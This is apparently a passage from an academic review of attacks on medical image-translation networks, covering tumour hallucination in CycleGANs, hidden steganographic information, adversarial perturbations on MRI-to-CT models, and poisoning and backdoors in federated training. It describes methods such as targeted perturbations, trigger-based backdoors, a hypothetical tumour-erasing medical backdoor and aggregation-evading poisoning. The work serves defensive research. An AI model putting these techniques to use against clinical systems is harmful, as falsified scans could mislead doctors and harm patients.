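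These comparisons did not include any GANs. Genzel and colleagues left out generative models but expected them to be about as robust as the networks they tested, reasoning that such methods usually contain more components based on the physics of the scan. That argument is weak for a GAN like DAGAN, whose generator only corrects the zero-filled image.

The lower bound applies to a GAN's generator, and there is some reason to expect an adversarial loss to worsen the trade-off. When the data barely distinguish a healthy brain from one with a lesion, a network trained on squared error tends towards an average of the two, with a faint lesion, which is wrong but stable. A discriminator may penalise the faint lesion as unrealistic and push the generator to output one image or the other. The generator then either always outputs the healthy brain and misses the lesion, or depends on the tiny difference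 in the data, so that a tiny perturbation can switch its output.

### Why the bound does not carry over directly to image translation

The algebra itself still works for a translation network $G$. If two patients have source images $s$ and $s'$ and true target images $t$ and $t'$, and $G$ predicts both targets to within $\eta$, then

$$\frac{\|G(s)-G(s')\|}{\|s-s'\|} \ge \frac{\|t-t'\|-2\eta}{\|s-s'\|}$$

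In reconstruction, a researcher can draw any lesion on an image, multiply by the forward model $A$ and calculate how much the measurements would change. Synthesis has no known equivalent of $A$ that turns a T2-weighted image into the matching T1-weighted one. Whether a lesion that is bright on T2 also changes the T1 image depends on the tissue, so researchers have to learn this from patient data.

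Counting pixels also does not measure how much of the target a source image determines, because the two images normally have the same number of pixels.

Pairs of real patients would usually give a weak bound, because two people's brains differ in many places, which makes $\|s-s'\|$ large. Scans of one patient before and after a lesion appears would be more informative if the lesion shows clearly in the target contrast and barely in the source. The bound would still require $G$ to be accurate for both scans, and training a CycleGAN on unpaired images does not require its output to match a patient's true target image.

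## Attacks on translation between image types

A translation GAN can erase or add a tumour even without an attack, because its discriminator checks whether an output looks real, not whether it is correct for the patient. A CycleGAN's losses can also make one of its two generators very sensitive to small changes in its input.

### How a GAN can mislead without an attacker

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) argues that a generator can learn to erase tumours when it is trained with losses that push its outputs, as a group, to resemble the target scans as a group. If half of the source scans show a tumour and none of the target scans used for training do, the discriminator can classify any output with a tumour as fake. The generator then has to erase every tumour for its outputs to pass as real.

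A little algebra extends it to less extreme mixtures. Let $p$ be the share of source scans with a tumour and $q$ the share of target training scans with one. The generator erases the tumour in a fraction $e$ of the scans that have one and adds a tumour to a fraction $a$ of the healthy scans. If the outputs match the target scans perfectly, then

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)a = q$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0$, the only solution is $e = 1$ and $a = 0$. With $q = 0.2$, the equation becomes $e = 0.6 + a$, so the generator must erase at least 60% of the tumours. With $q = 1$, it must add a tumour to every healthy scan. Equal shares allow the correct translation, $e = a = 0$, but also allow others. Training matches the two groups only approximately, so a real network may not reach these figures, but the loss favours changes in the same direction.

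The cycle-consistency loss does not necessarily prevent the first generator from removing a tumour. The first generator can leave a faint trace of the tumour in the healthy-looking image, and the second can use the trace to put the tumour back. Without such a trace, the second generator could not restore the tumour, and the loss would penalise its removal.

A pix2pix discriminator receives the source scan along with the translation, so it can penalise a translation that loses a tumour. Cohen and colleagues still expected some bias, because a discriminator may use little of its capacity for features that are rare in training. A network trained on pixel error alone is not trained to match a distribution of images, but it can still fail on a disease that was absent from its training data.

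#### The experiment with FLAIR and T1 scans

Cohen and colleagues translated synthetic brain scans from the BRATS 2013 collection from FLAIR (a T2-type contrast that suppresses fluid) to T1-weighted images. They had 1,700 slices, half with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. They trained a CycleGAN, a conditional GAN and a network with only a pixel loss, each at 11 proportions of tumour slices from 0% to 100%, for a total of 33 models. They then used a separate classifier to determine whether each translated test slice showed a tumour.

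The CycleGAN was the most sensitive to the training mixture. The more tumours its target set contained, the more of its outputs the classifier labelled as tumours, whether or not the source slice had one. The conditional GAN's outputs were labelled more consistently, but their pixel error varied with the mixture, and in the sample images the tumour grew as the share of tumour slices rose. The pixel-loss network was the most consistent and failed mainly when trained on no tumours. When trained only on tumour slices, it could still translate healthy ones, probably because every tumour slice also contains healthy tissue.

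The classifier labelled only 80% of test slices correctly, so the trend across the 11 mixtures is more reliable than the result for any one model. The comparison between losses is also uneven. For the CycleGAN, the researchers kept the source set at half healthy slices and varied only the target set. The other two models needed paired images, so their source and target sets always had the same share of tumours. Some of the CycleGAN's extra bias therefore comes from the mismatch between its source and target sets, although only a method that accepts unpaired data can have such a mismatch.

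A hospital could accidentally give the two image sets different proportions of healthy people, for example by combining patients' FLAIR scans with healthy volunteers' T1 scans. Someone who chose the target scans could do this deliberately, which would be a form of poisoning. Matching the proportions does not guarantee safety. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues trained an unpaired CycleGAN on T1 and T2 slices from the same pool of tumour patients, and it still smoothed over some subtle lesions.

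Cohen and colleagues advised against using translated images for diagnosis without a way to verify them, but did not object to using them as extra training data for other models. *StaX-Net* (2026), which proposes a GAN for predicting MRI from CT, still describes anatomical hallucination as a severe clinical risk.

### Information that CycleGAN hides in its output

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such hidden traces in a CycleGAN that turned aerial photographs into maps and back. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, yet the second generator reproduced the dots exactly when it turned the map back into a photograph.

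A map omits roof colours and individual trees, so many different photographs correspond to the same map. The cycle loss nevertheless penalises any difference between the original photograph and the one reconstructed from the map. The first generator therefore encodes the missing details in the map as a pattern too faint to notice. The pattern became visible when the researchers amplified the local contrast of an apparently blank area.

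#### Why hidden information causes sensitivity

As before, let $G$ translate the source image $s$ and let $F$ translate the result back. Chu and colleagues added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstructed photograph changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|F(G(s)+z) - F(G(s))\|_1$$

$V$ nearly reached its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256 of the brightness range, about three grey levels in an 8-bit image. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise did little damage, so most of the hidden information was in fine, faint patterns rather than in the map's visible shapes.

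The inequality that limits reconstruction methods explains why $F$ has to be so sensitive. Take two photographs $s$ and $s'$ that differ only in details the map should omit, and suppose that the cycle restores each to within $\eta$. Then

$$\frac{\|F(G(s)) - F(G(s'))\|}{\|G(s) - G(s')\|} \ge \frac{\|s - s'\| - 2\eta}{\|G(s) - G(s')\|}$$

If two photographs differ by 1, their maps differ by only 0.02 and $\eta = 0.1$, then $F$ must amplify the difference at least 40-fold. $G$ shrinks the difference between the photographs, much as the scanner shrinks the difference between two patients in reconstruction, and training rewards $F$ for magnifying it again.

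Chu and colleagues also mounted a targeted attack. They chose a photograph $x^*$, started from an unrelated map and used gradient descent to find a map $y$ that minimises

$$\|F(y) - x^*\|$$

For almost any starting map, they found another that looked the same but made $F$ produce the chosen photograph. They set no explicit limit on the size of the change, and judged by eye that it was invisible. The change needed became smaller as training went on. They concluded that training was making $F$ easier to attack, since the cycle loss has nearly the same form as the attacker's objective.

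#### Which generator is affected

These results all concern $F$, the generator that turns the simpler image into the more detailed one. The experiments do not show that the generator from photographs to maps is equally sensitive.

The direction of translation may matter in the same way for medical images. MRI separates soft tissues that look nearly alike on CT, so a CycleGAN trained on both might hide soft-tissue detail in its synthetic CT. The CT-to-MRI generator would then be sensitive, but radiotherapy planning uses the MRI-to-CT generator. T1- and T2-weighted images each contain information that the other lacks, so either generator could be affected. Chu and colleagues did not test medical images, and pix2pix lacks the cycle loss that creates this weakness.

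#### Attempts to remove the hidden pattern

The behaviour also occurs on other datasets and in models other than CycleGAN. In *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) found it in UNIT and in a version of MUNIT with an added cycle loss. UNIT encodes both image types in a shared form, while MUNIT separates content from style. In one example, a CycleGAN that converted video-game street scenes into label maps marked a car as part building and part tree, but still reconstructed the car perfectly. A low cycle loss therefore does not show that the translated image is right, and a tumour could disappear from a synthetic scan while the loss stayed low.

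They tried two changes to training. The first adds faint random noise to the translated image before the return trip, which disturbs the hidden pattern. The second adds another discriminator, which receives the original image and its reconstruction in random order and is trained to identify the original. The table gives their sensitivity score, which sums the change in the reconstruction over a range of noise levels. A lower score is better.

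| Model | Game scenes | Aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 446.9 | 251.2 |
| CycleGAN with noise in training | 94.2 | 222.2 |
| CycleGAN with guessing discriminator | 212.6 | 235.4 |
| UNIT | 361.5 | 528.2 |
| MUNIT with cycle loss | 245.0 | 687.3 |

Adding noise in training cut the score by almost four fifths on the game scenes but by only about a tenth on the aerial photographs. Some of the gain on the game scenes may have come from the weight of the cycle loss, which the researchers reduced there from 10 to 5 in one direction and 3 in the other. They left the weight at 10 for the aerial photographs and for a third experiment, which translated between two computer-generated actors. In that third experiment the score still fell from 6.5 to 1.1, so noise can evidently help without a lower weight, though not reliably.

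These tests used random noise, so they do not show how the retrained networks would respond to an attack. The one test of this kind on MRI has the same limitation. In *Robustness via Uncertainty-aware Cycle Consistency*, Upadhyay, Chen and Akata (2021) trained CycleGAN-type models on clean images, including T1- and T2-weighted brain scans, and tested them on images with added noise. Their own model estimates the likely size of the error at each pixel and how often extreme errors occur. They report that it was more robust than earlier methods to noise absent from training, and that its uncertainty estimates tracked its actual errors. An attacker who knew the model could still look for a perturbation that changed the output image while keeping the estimated uncertainty low.

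### Attacks on translation GANs outside medicine

Researchers have attacked the input of translation GANs directly, though mostly on images of faces, street scenes and paintings. *Robust Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) tested adversarial examples on a conditional GAN and noted that hardly anyone had studied such attacks on image translation. Several studies followed in 2020.

Wang, Cho and Yoon (2020), in *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked both paired and unpaired translation. One of their methods searches for a single perturbation that works on many images, using an ordinary image classifier in place of the translation network. Another shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, and a third rotates, moves or rescales the whole image. In one example, a rotation of 2° was enough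 to change the output, similar to the effect of rotating knee images in reconstruction.

*Adversarial Attack Against Images Classification based on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2024) describes how Yeh and colleagues attacked CycleGAN, pix2pix and pix2pixHD, a high-resolution successor to pix2pix. Some of their perturbations badly distorted the output, while others made the network return the input almost unchanged. A hospital would quickly notice either result, because a badly distorted scan is unusable and a supposed T2 image that still looks like a T1 image is obviously wrong.

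#### One step against many

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020) give the clearest figures in *Disrupting Deepfakes*. They wanted to protect people's photographs from unwanted editing, so they perturbed each image to push the network's output as far as possible from its output on the original image. They counted an attack as successful if the change in output was large enough to be very noticeable. The attacker had the network's weights and could change each input value by at most 0.05, except where the table gives a different limit.

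| Network and task | One step (FGSM) | 20 steps (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, hair colour and other facial attributes | 100% | 100% |
| pix2pixHD, street scenes | 96% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, zebras to horses | 21% | 100% |
| CycleGAN, photographs to Monet paintings | 22% | 100% |
| GANimation, facial expressions | 0% | 30.4% |
| GANimation, limit of 0.1 | 1.5% | 83.7% |

An attack with 20 steps disrupted every CycleGAN image, although a one-step test with the same limit could make the network seem fairly robust. GANimation was more robust than the other networks at the smaller budget, but not at the larger one.

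Adversarial training protected StarGAN much less against a ten-step attack than against a one-step attack. Ruiz and colleagues retrained the model by giving perturbed images to both the generator and the discriminator. The one-step attack then disrupted 17.2% of outputs, down from 100%, but the ten-step attack still disrupted 87.6%. When they retrained only the generator, the figures were 15.6% and about 95%. Testing with the one-step attack alone would therefore have made generator-only training look like the better defence, although it was weaker against the ten-step attack.

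These experiments show that common GAN translators, including CycleGAN and a close relative of pix2pix, can be very vulnerable to white-box attacks. The attacks mainly aimed to cause obvious damage, whereas a medical attacker would want a doctor to believe a false scan. Ruiz and colleagues also made GANimation leave a face almost unchanged when it should have altered the expression. This goal is more specific but easy to achieve, because GANimation first computes a mask of the areas to replace and returns the original image if the mask is empty. The attack by Chu and colleagues, which produced a photograph of their choice, is closer to the medical threat.

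### An attack on MRI-to-CT networks

*RobMedNAS* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attacked networks that predict CT from brain MRI. The networks were all U-Nets with no discriminator. The data came from 79 patients who had both scans on the same day, with 182 slices per patient. Of these patients, 63 were used for training, 9 for validation and 7 for testing.

The attack used a single FGSM step on the MRI scan to increase the squared error between the synthetic and real CT. The researchers had rescaled the brightness of each MRI scan to a standard deviation of 1, so $\varepsilon = 0.06$ is 6% of that standard deviation. They found the changes too subtle to see even at $\varepsilon = 0.15$.

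The baseline was a U-Net that the same group had earlier designed by hand. They tried two ways to make it more robust. One was adversarial training, in which each training slice had a 50% chance of being replaced by its FGSM version with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The other was to change the architecture and train the new network normally.

#### How the search works

The search assembles a U-Net from blocks and looks for the combination that best withstands an attack. Each block has four optional convolution branches, at least one of which must be active, giving 15 patterns. There are 6 choices for the number of filters and 5 for a component that reweights the feature channels, so each block has

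$$15 \times 6 \times 5 = 450$$

versions. The deepest network has ten blocks, five in each half, and therefore $450^{10}$ or about $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ possible forms.

There were too many networks to train them all, so Zhang and colleagues ran searches of 200 short trials each. In each trial, they trained one candidate for ten epochs using data from six patients (four for training, one for validation and one for testing), attacked it with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and recorded its score.

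RobMedNAS-R picks candidates at random. RobMedNAS-T uses a tree-structured Parzen estimator, which divides the candidates already tried into good and bad groups, estimates how often each design choice occurs in each group, and proposes designs whose choices are more typical of the good group. The researchers ran each search 15 times, trained the 15 resulting architectures on the full training set, and kept the one that best withstood the attack on the test patients' images. For comparison, they trained 15 architectures picked at random without any search and kept the best of those.

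#### Results

The attack degraded bone the most. The table gives the Dice coefficient between the synthetic and real CT for bone and soft tissue, before and after the attack at $\varepsilon = 0.06$.

| Model | Bone, clean | Bone, attacked | Soft tissue, clean | Soft tissue, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.786 | 0.539 | 0.921 | 0.839 |
| Baseline with adversarial training | 0.775 | 0.742 | 0.908 | 0.900 |
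| Best of 15 random architectures | 0.754 | 0.651 | 0.901 | 0.875 |
| RobMedNAS-R | 0.801 | 0.678 | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| RobMedNAS-T | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.920 | 0.905 |

The mean absolute error in bone rose from 27 to 50 for the baseline, from 29 to 32 with adversarial training and from 27 to 33 for RobMedNAS-T.

Adversarial training protected bone best but slightly reduced performance on clean scans. RobMedNAS-T avoided most of that reduction and did slightly better on attacked soft tissue. Zhang and colleagues say its clean bone Dice is 0.03 higher than that of the adversarially trained network, but the figures they report, 0.782 and 0.775, differ by only 0.007.

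Retraining the chosen architecture from different random starting weights changed the results considerably, but on average it remained more robust than the baseline. It also remained more robust when the researchers varied the training patients.

#### How much weight the results can bear

The drop in the baseline's score is convincing evidence that the baseline is vulnerable, because a stronger attack could only have increased the drop. The evidence that the two defences work is much weaker.

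The adversarially trained network was tested against the same one-step method used in its training, and a network can learn to resist that step without resisting others. The StarGAN results show how large the difference can be. StarGAN had trained on ten-step attacks with twice the test budget and still failed against ten-step attacks in 87.6% of cases. The gap may be smaller for the MRI-to-CT networks, because Ruiz and colleagues measured distance from the network's own output, which gives a poor gradient at the first step, while Zhang and colleagues measured error against the real CT. Even so, a one-step test cannot establish how well either defence would resist PGD. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PGD and other methods could be more effective.

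Selection also inflates the reported scores of the searched architectures, because the researchers used the test patients both to choose the best of 15 and to report its score. If all 15 were equally robust and their scores varied only by chance, the best would still be expected to score about 1.7 standard deviations above their average. The random architectures had the same advantage, and their results indicate how much it could matter. The best of them scored 0.651 on attacked bone, about two thirds of the way from the baseline's 0.539 to RobMedNAS-T's 0.712. On average, the guided search found less robust architectures than the random search, though its best result was better.

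Seven test patients also leave little room for statistics. The study used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two models across patients, and corrected for three comparisons. If the test was two-sided, the smallest possible corrected p-value with seven patients is

$$3 \times \frac{2}{2^7} \approx 0.047$$

A difference could therefore be significant at the 5% level only if all seven patients changed in the same direction. This happened for bone under attack with each of the three selected architectures, which is some evidence of a real improvement over the baseline. However, the test does not correct for choosing the best of 15, and the published results compare the architectures with a baseline that was not trained to resist attacks, not with adversarial training.

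The medical consequences are also unclear. A misplaced skull boundary could alter a radiotherapy plan, because the planning software uses CT values to estimate how much radiation the tissue absorbs, but Zhang and colleagues did not calculate doses. They did not try to create a specific error either, whereas Buğday and colleagues tried to insert a white line into reconstructed images. The attack needed the patient's real CT, which a hospital that plans from MRI alone would not have. As in reconstruction, an attacker could instead use the network's output for the unaltered MRI.

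### How far this applies to GANs that translate MRI

A limited literature search found no study that attacked the input of a GAN translating MRI into another contrast or into CT, and the only attack on MRI translation it found was RobMedNAS. *MITS-GAN* (Pasqualino, Guarnera and colleagues) adds perturbations to CT scans to disrupt a GAN that forges them, but the forging GAN edits CT and does not translate MRI.

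The evidence that these GANs are vulnerable is therefore indirect. Attacks outside medicine succeeded against the same families of GAN, and RobMedNAS shows that MRI-to-CT translation can be fragile even without a discriminator. The networks used with and without a discriminator overlap considerably. *Dosimetric Validation of a GAN-Based Pseudo-CT Generation for MRI-Only Stereotactic Brain Radiotherapy* uses a pix2pix GAN whose generator is a seven-layer U-Net, and its brain slices are 256 × 256 pixels, as in RobMedNAS. FGSM and PGD therefore work on it as they do on a U-Net trained without a discriminator.

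The damage these attacks would do is harder to predict. It can depend on the rest of the system as well as on how the adversarial loss affects the weights. The prostate GAN in *Synthetic CT generation for MRI-guided adaptive radiotherapy in prostate cancer* also has a U-Net generator, but it translates slices in three orientations and combines the results. This would dilute the effect of a perturbation that affects only one orientation. An attacker who knew this could include all three orientations in the gradient calculation, but a single perturbation would then have to work in all of them at once.

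The DAGAN experiments lacked a comparison that would be fairly easy to make here. Researchers could train the same MRI-to-CT U-Net with and without an adversarial loss, on the same patients, and attack both versions with PGD at several budgets. An untargeted attack would show which network's output distorts more, while a targeted attack on a small region of bone or a lesion would show which network an attacker could more easily use to mislead a doctor.

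## Corrupted training data

Poisoned training data is hard to catch in federated learning, because none of the participating hospitals can inspect the others' scans.

### How one hospital's data reaches the shared model

The standard method is federated averaging. A server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own patients and returns the new weights, which the server averages to start the next round:

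$$w^{(r+1)} = \sum_i p_i\,w_i^{(r)} \qquad p_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here $w_i^{(r)}$ is the version that hospital $i$ returns in round $r$, and $m_i$ is the hospital's number of training cases, so hospitals with more cases count for more.

Suppose four hospitals of equal size each return a value for the same weight. Three return 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and the fourth, which has trained on corrupted scans, returns 5.00. The average is 1.63, far above the values from the other three. If the fourth returned 500, the average would be about 125, so there is no limit to how far one hospital can shift it. In the next round, the other three hospitals start from the corrupted average. Their training may move the weight part of the way back, but the fourth hospital then shifts the average away again.

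*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) concedes that a hospital is harder to take over or fake than an ordinary user's device. But a badly calibrated scanner or a labelling mistake can corrupt a model update even without an attacker.

### A poisoned hospital in a federated GAN

Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, poisoned a GAN that generates pictures of skin lesions from random numbers. They simulated four hospitals with 1,000 images each from ISIC, a public skin-cancer collection. Each hospital trained its own generator and discriminator but sent only the generator's weights to the server, because a discriminator processes real patients' images and its updates could leak them.

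One hospital, the attacker, pasted the same patch of random colours into the bottom right corner of all its training images. The patch measured 16 × 16 pixels in a 256 × 256 image, or 0.39% of the area. The attacker could change only its training images, because Jin and Li assumed that trusted hardware forces every hospital to run the training program correctly.

The patch gives the local discriminator an easy rule: images with the patch are real and images without it are generated. Jin and Li saw this discriminator's loss fall almost to zero at the very start of training. A generator learns little from a discriminator that is never wrong. It minimises $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, where $z$ is the random input. If $a$ is the discriminator's raw score and $D=\sigma(a)$ is that score squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, then

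$$\frac{d}{da}\log(1-\sigma(a)) = -\sigma(a) = -D$$

The generator receives a strong signal when the discriminator cannot distinguish real images from generated ones ($D = 0.5$), but the signal is 500 times weaker when $D = 0.001$. The local generator deteriorates, and averaging spreads the damage to the other hospitals.

Jin and Li proposed two defences. In the first, each hospital reports its generator's loss, and the server runs an isolation forest on the losses. This algorithm splits the values at random points and flags any value that separates from the rest after few splits. When the algorithm flags a hospital for the $c$-th time, the server multiplies that hospital's weight in the average by $0.9^c$. Ten flags multiply the weight by $0.9^{1+2+\dots+10} = 0.9^{55}$, which reduces it to about 0.3% of its original value, before the server rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

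The other defence replaces the adversarial loss with a Wasserstein loss and a gradient penalty, which keep the generator's training signal usable even when the discriminator is very accurate. The table gives the FID, for which lower is better.

| Training | FID |
|---|---|
| No attack | 121.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 393.9 |
| Attack, outlier detection | 131.7 |
| Attack, Wasserstein loss | 110.4 |
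| Attack, both defences | 102.5 |

The versions with the Wasserstein loss scored better than the unattacked GAN, but that GAN used the ordinary loss. Without an unattacked GAN trained on the Wasserstein loss, the table cannot show how much damage remained. With the Wasserstein loss alone, the patch was still visible in some generated images. A likely reason is that the generator, now receiving a useful signal, learned to draw the patch.

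The journal follow-up, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), used a GAN that generates images for a given diagnosis. Jin and Li tested it on ISIC skin images and 5,856 chest X-rays, with patches of up to 64 × 64 pixels. The 32 × 32 patch did the most harm on the skin images, so harm did not always increase with patch size.

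The outlier detection method, called FedDetect, had a lower (better) average LPIPS on both datasets than retraining on clean images, flipping or rotating the training images, or using a server rule that reverses the update wherever too few hospitals agree on its direction. On the skin images, FedDetect scored 0.73, and the alternatives scored 0.84 to 1.00. The comparison did not include a median.

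They also trained classifiers on real images plus 1,000 synthetic images per class. With 500 real skin images per class, accuracy was 0.73 without synthetic images and 0.80 with images from the GAN protected by FedDetect. Adding images from the undefended GAN could make the classifier less accurate than training on real images alone.

Neither paper tested MRI. Jin and Li also divided each dataset among the simulated hospitals at random, which made the hospitals unusually alike. In a real federation, a hospital with an unusual scanner or unusual patients might have an unusual loss, and FedDetect could then suppress uncorrupted data. FedDetect also acts only when it flags fewer than half of the hospitals, so in a group of four it must flag exactly one.

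### Noise in a federated MRI-to-CT network

The most relevant MRI experiment is in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, where Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026) poisoned a network that predicts CT from brain MRI. RobMedNAS attacked the same task, but after training. The poisoned network was a U-Net with about 27 million weights and no discriminator, so the results do not directly concern GANs.

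The data came from 102 patients at five centres. Centres A to D, with 15, 14, 21 and 29 patients, trained the network together for 20 rounds. Data from Centre E, with 23 patients, were used only for external testing. The scanners differed in manufacturer, field strength and resolution. During local training, an extra penalty helped keep each centre's model close to the shared model.

In each poisoned run, one training centre mixed noise into both its MRI and its CT scans:

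$$x_{poisoned} = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,n$$

The noise $n$ had the same mean and standard deviation as the scan $x$, and $\gamma$ was 0.1, 0.5 or 1. At $\gamma=1$, none of the original scan remained, so the hospital was training the network to predict random noise from unrelated random noise.

The table gives the mean absolute error when centre D, the largest, was the poisoned one. Errors are in Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

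| Method and noise at D | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, none | 87 | 119 | 95 | 107 |
| Averaging, 10% | 95 | 135 | 99 | 121 |
| Averaging, 50% | 186 | 229 | 182 | 207 |
| Averaging, 100% | 765 | 790 | 740 | 787 |
| Median, none | 89 | 109 | 98 | 109 |
| Median, 10% | 87 | 113 | 95 | 109 |
| Median, 50% | 83 | 110 | 96 | 114 |
| Median, 100% | 85 | 123 | 127 | 131 |

With pure noise at centre D, averaging produced synthetic CTs without recognisable anatomy, including for patients at centre E, which took no part in training. Poisoning C was about as destructive, with errors of 504 to 842 HU, whereas poisoning A or B gave errors of 183 to 249 HU. Raggio and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger amounts of data at C and D. If the averaging weights are proportional to patient numbers, D accounts for 37% of the average and B for only 18%.

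#### How the median limits the damage

Instead of averaging, the server can take the median of each weight separately. With four hospitals, this means dropping the highest and lowest values and averaging the two in the middle. For the earlier values of 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 5.00, the result is

$$\frac{0.50+0.60}{2} = 0.55$$

The median would still be 0.55 if the fourth hospital returned 500, and it would be 0.45 if that hospital returned a very low value. The attacker can therefore move the median only between 0.45 and 0.55. This range depends on how much the honest hospitals disagree. If they returned 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, it would widen to 0.35 to 0.65.

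On clean data, the method raised error by 2 to 5 HU at A, C, D and E and lowered it by 10 HU at B. These differences are small given that each training hospital kept only about a fifth of its patients for testing, roughly three to six people.

The median did not remove all the damage. With pure noise at D, the error was still 28 HU above its clean level at C and 22 HU above it at E. Some of this increase may come from losing D's real scans rather than from the noise. D supplied 29 of the 79 patients at the training centres, and its scans came from the same public collection as E's.

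Malkani's *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing each attacked federation with one in which the attacking hospital was absent. ("Byzantine" participants behave arbitrarily, through malice or faults.) When the largest hospital in a skin-image federation attacked, methods that ignore hospital size lost 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points of accuracy from the missing honest data and 2.3 to 3.8 points from the attack itself. The study did not include MRI data, and Raggio and colleagues did not train a version without D, so the split in their experiment is unknown.

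Other robust methods offer little when there are only four hospitals. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five hospitals to tolerate one bad one. The trimmed mean, which discards the extremes before averaging, is identical to the median when there are four. Malkani also tested a median that gives larger hospitals more weight, but a hospital with over half the data determines the result alone.

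Even the unweighted median can be unfair, because it discounts the most unusual updates, which may come from an honest hospital whose patients differ from those elsewhere.

#### Why 10% noise was hard to distinguish

At 10% noise, the median had a lower error than averaging in 11 of 16 comparisons (four poisoned centres, each with results for four other centres). All five exceptions occurred when A or B, the two smallest hospitals, supplied the noisy data. In those cases, the averaging result differed by less than 4 HU from its clean-data result, so there was little for the median to correct.

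A scan with 10% noise keeps its average brightness and about 91% of its standard deviation. Scanners at different hospitals can easily differ by that much. The clean model's errors already ranged from 69 HU at hospital D to 119 HU at hospital B, while 10% noise added at most 16 HU at any hospital. Raggio and colleagues therefore suggest that the noise is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between hospitals. They did not measure how much the hospitals' updates differed, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

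A value within the honest range can move the median more than the average. If the fourth hospital returns 0.55, well within that range, the average of all four values is 0.5125 and the median is 0.525, which is further from the honest value of 0.50.

A deliberate attacker can exploit this without using noise at all. In an attack called A Little Is Enough, which Malkani describes, the attacker shifts each weight from the honest mean $\mu$ by a chosen number $z$ of honest standard deviations $\sigma$:

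$$w_{attack} = \mu - z\sigma$$

In the example, $\mu$ is 0.50 and $\sigma$ is 0.10, so with $z=1$ the attacker returns 0.40, the same value that one honest hospital returned. The median falls to 0.45, the lowest value that any attack could produce, so for that one weight the attacker gives up no influence by staying inconspicuous.

### Noise and deliberate deception

Random noise degrades a network's output without steering it toward any chosen error. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) classes it as untargeted poisoning. At 100%, anyone who looked at the synthetic CTs would stop using them. Raggio and colleagues, who did not calculate doses, worry more about small, systematic errors in HU values, which could pass a visual check and enter a radiotherapy dose calculation.

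The attack that Jin and Li call a backdoor needs no trigger. Their GAN takes only random numbers as input, so no one supplies the patch and every user gets bad images. Their stated aim was to make the images useless for medical research rather than to produce a false diagnosis.

Researchers have also built GAN backdoors that depend on a trigger. The attacker trains the GAN to produce a chosen image when it receives a particular random input. *The Devil is in the GAN* (2021) is an early paper on backdoors in generative models.

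For a network that receives a scan, the trigger can be part of the scan. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *I2I Backdoor*, planted such backdoors in networks that remove noise from photographs or sharpen them. The training objective has one term for normal behaviour and one for the backdoor:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|F(X_n)-Y_n\|_2 + \|F(X_b)-Y_b\|_2$$

$F$ is the network, $X_n$ a normal input and $Y_n$ its correct output. $X_b$ is an input with the trigger, and $Y_b$ is the attacker's chosen output, for which Jiang and colleagues used an unrelated picture of a bug. The trigger is an adversarial perturbation that they optimised on a few images so that it would push the network towards $Y_b$ even before the backdoor training. They also trained a denoiser whose output looked normal but misled a separate image classifier.

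They excluded GANs on the grounds that image-to-image networks have no generator or discriminator, but pix2pix and CycleGAN are image-to-image networks with both. An attacker could presumably add the backdoor term to a GAN's training objective, although the discriminator might interfere. In a medical version, $X_b$ might be a T1-weighted scan with a faint pattern and $Y_b$ the matching T2-weighted scan with its tumour removed. None of these studies tried this on MRI.

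Jiang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. A hospital in a federation controls only its own share of the training, but it could add triggered pairs to otherwise genuine data. Its update might then look ordinary, because most of its scans would still train the model on the correct task. A median limits how far each weight can move, but it might not remove the backdoor. Raggio and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single participant planted a backdoor in one round by sending altered weights large enough to replace the shared model. The median would work better against that attack because it discards extreme values.

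There is evidence that backdoors can be effective in medical models outside image synthesis. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024) mislabelled a small share of the training data for a model that matches chest X-rays with text. With one kind of trigger, the attack succeeded in over 90% of cases. The model classifies images rather than creating them, but the experiment, unlike the noise experiments, tested whether an attacker could cause a chosen error.

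### Secure aggregation hides what the median needs

A server that receives each hospital's update can learn about that hospital's patients. Raggio and colleagues tested whether the server could tell if a particular MRI-CT pair was in a hospital's training data. The attack reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An attempt to reconstruct the MRI scans recovered only coarse shapes.

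Secure aggregation lowered the AUC to between 0.23 and 0.56 without reducing image quality. Raggio and colleagues describe these values as near random, but centre A's 0.23 is well below chance. An attacker who knew to reverse the guesses there would reach 0.77. With so little data, the low value may be an accident, but it needs checking.

In secure aggregation, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two hospitals hold 0.40 and 0.50 and share the number 7, they send 7.40 and −6.50. The sum is still 0.90, but neither message reveals the original value. The server can therefore compute an average but not a median, because the masked values are no longer in the right order.

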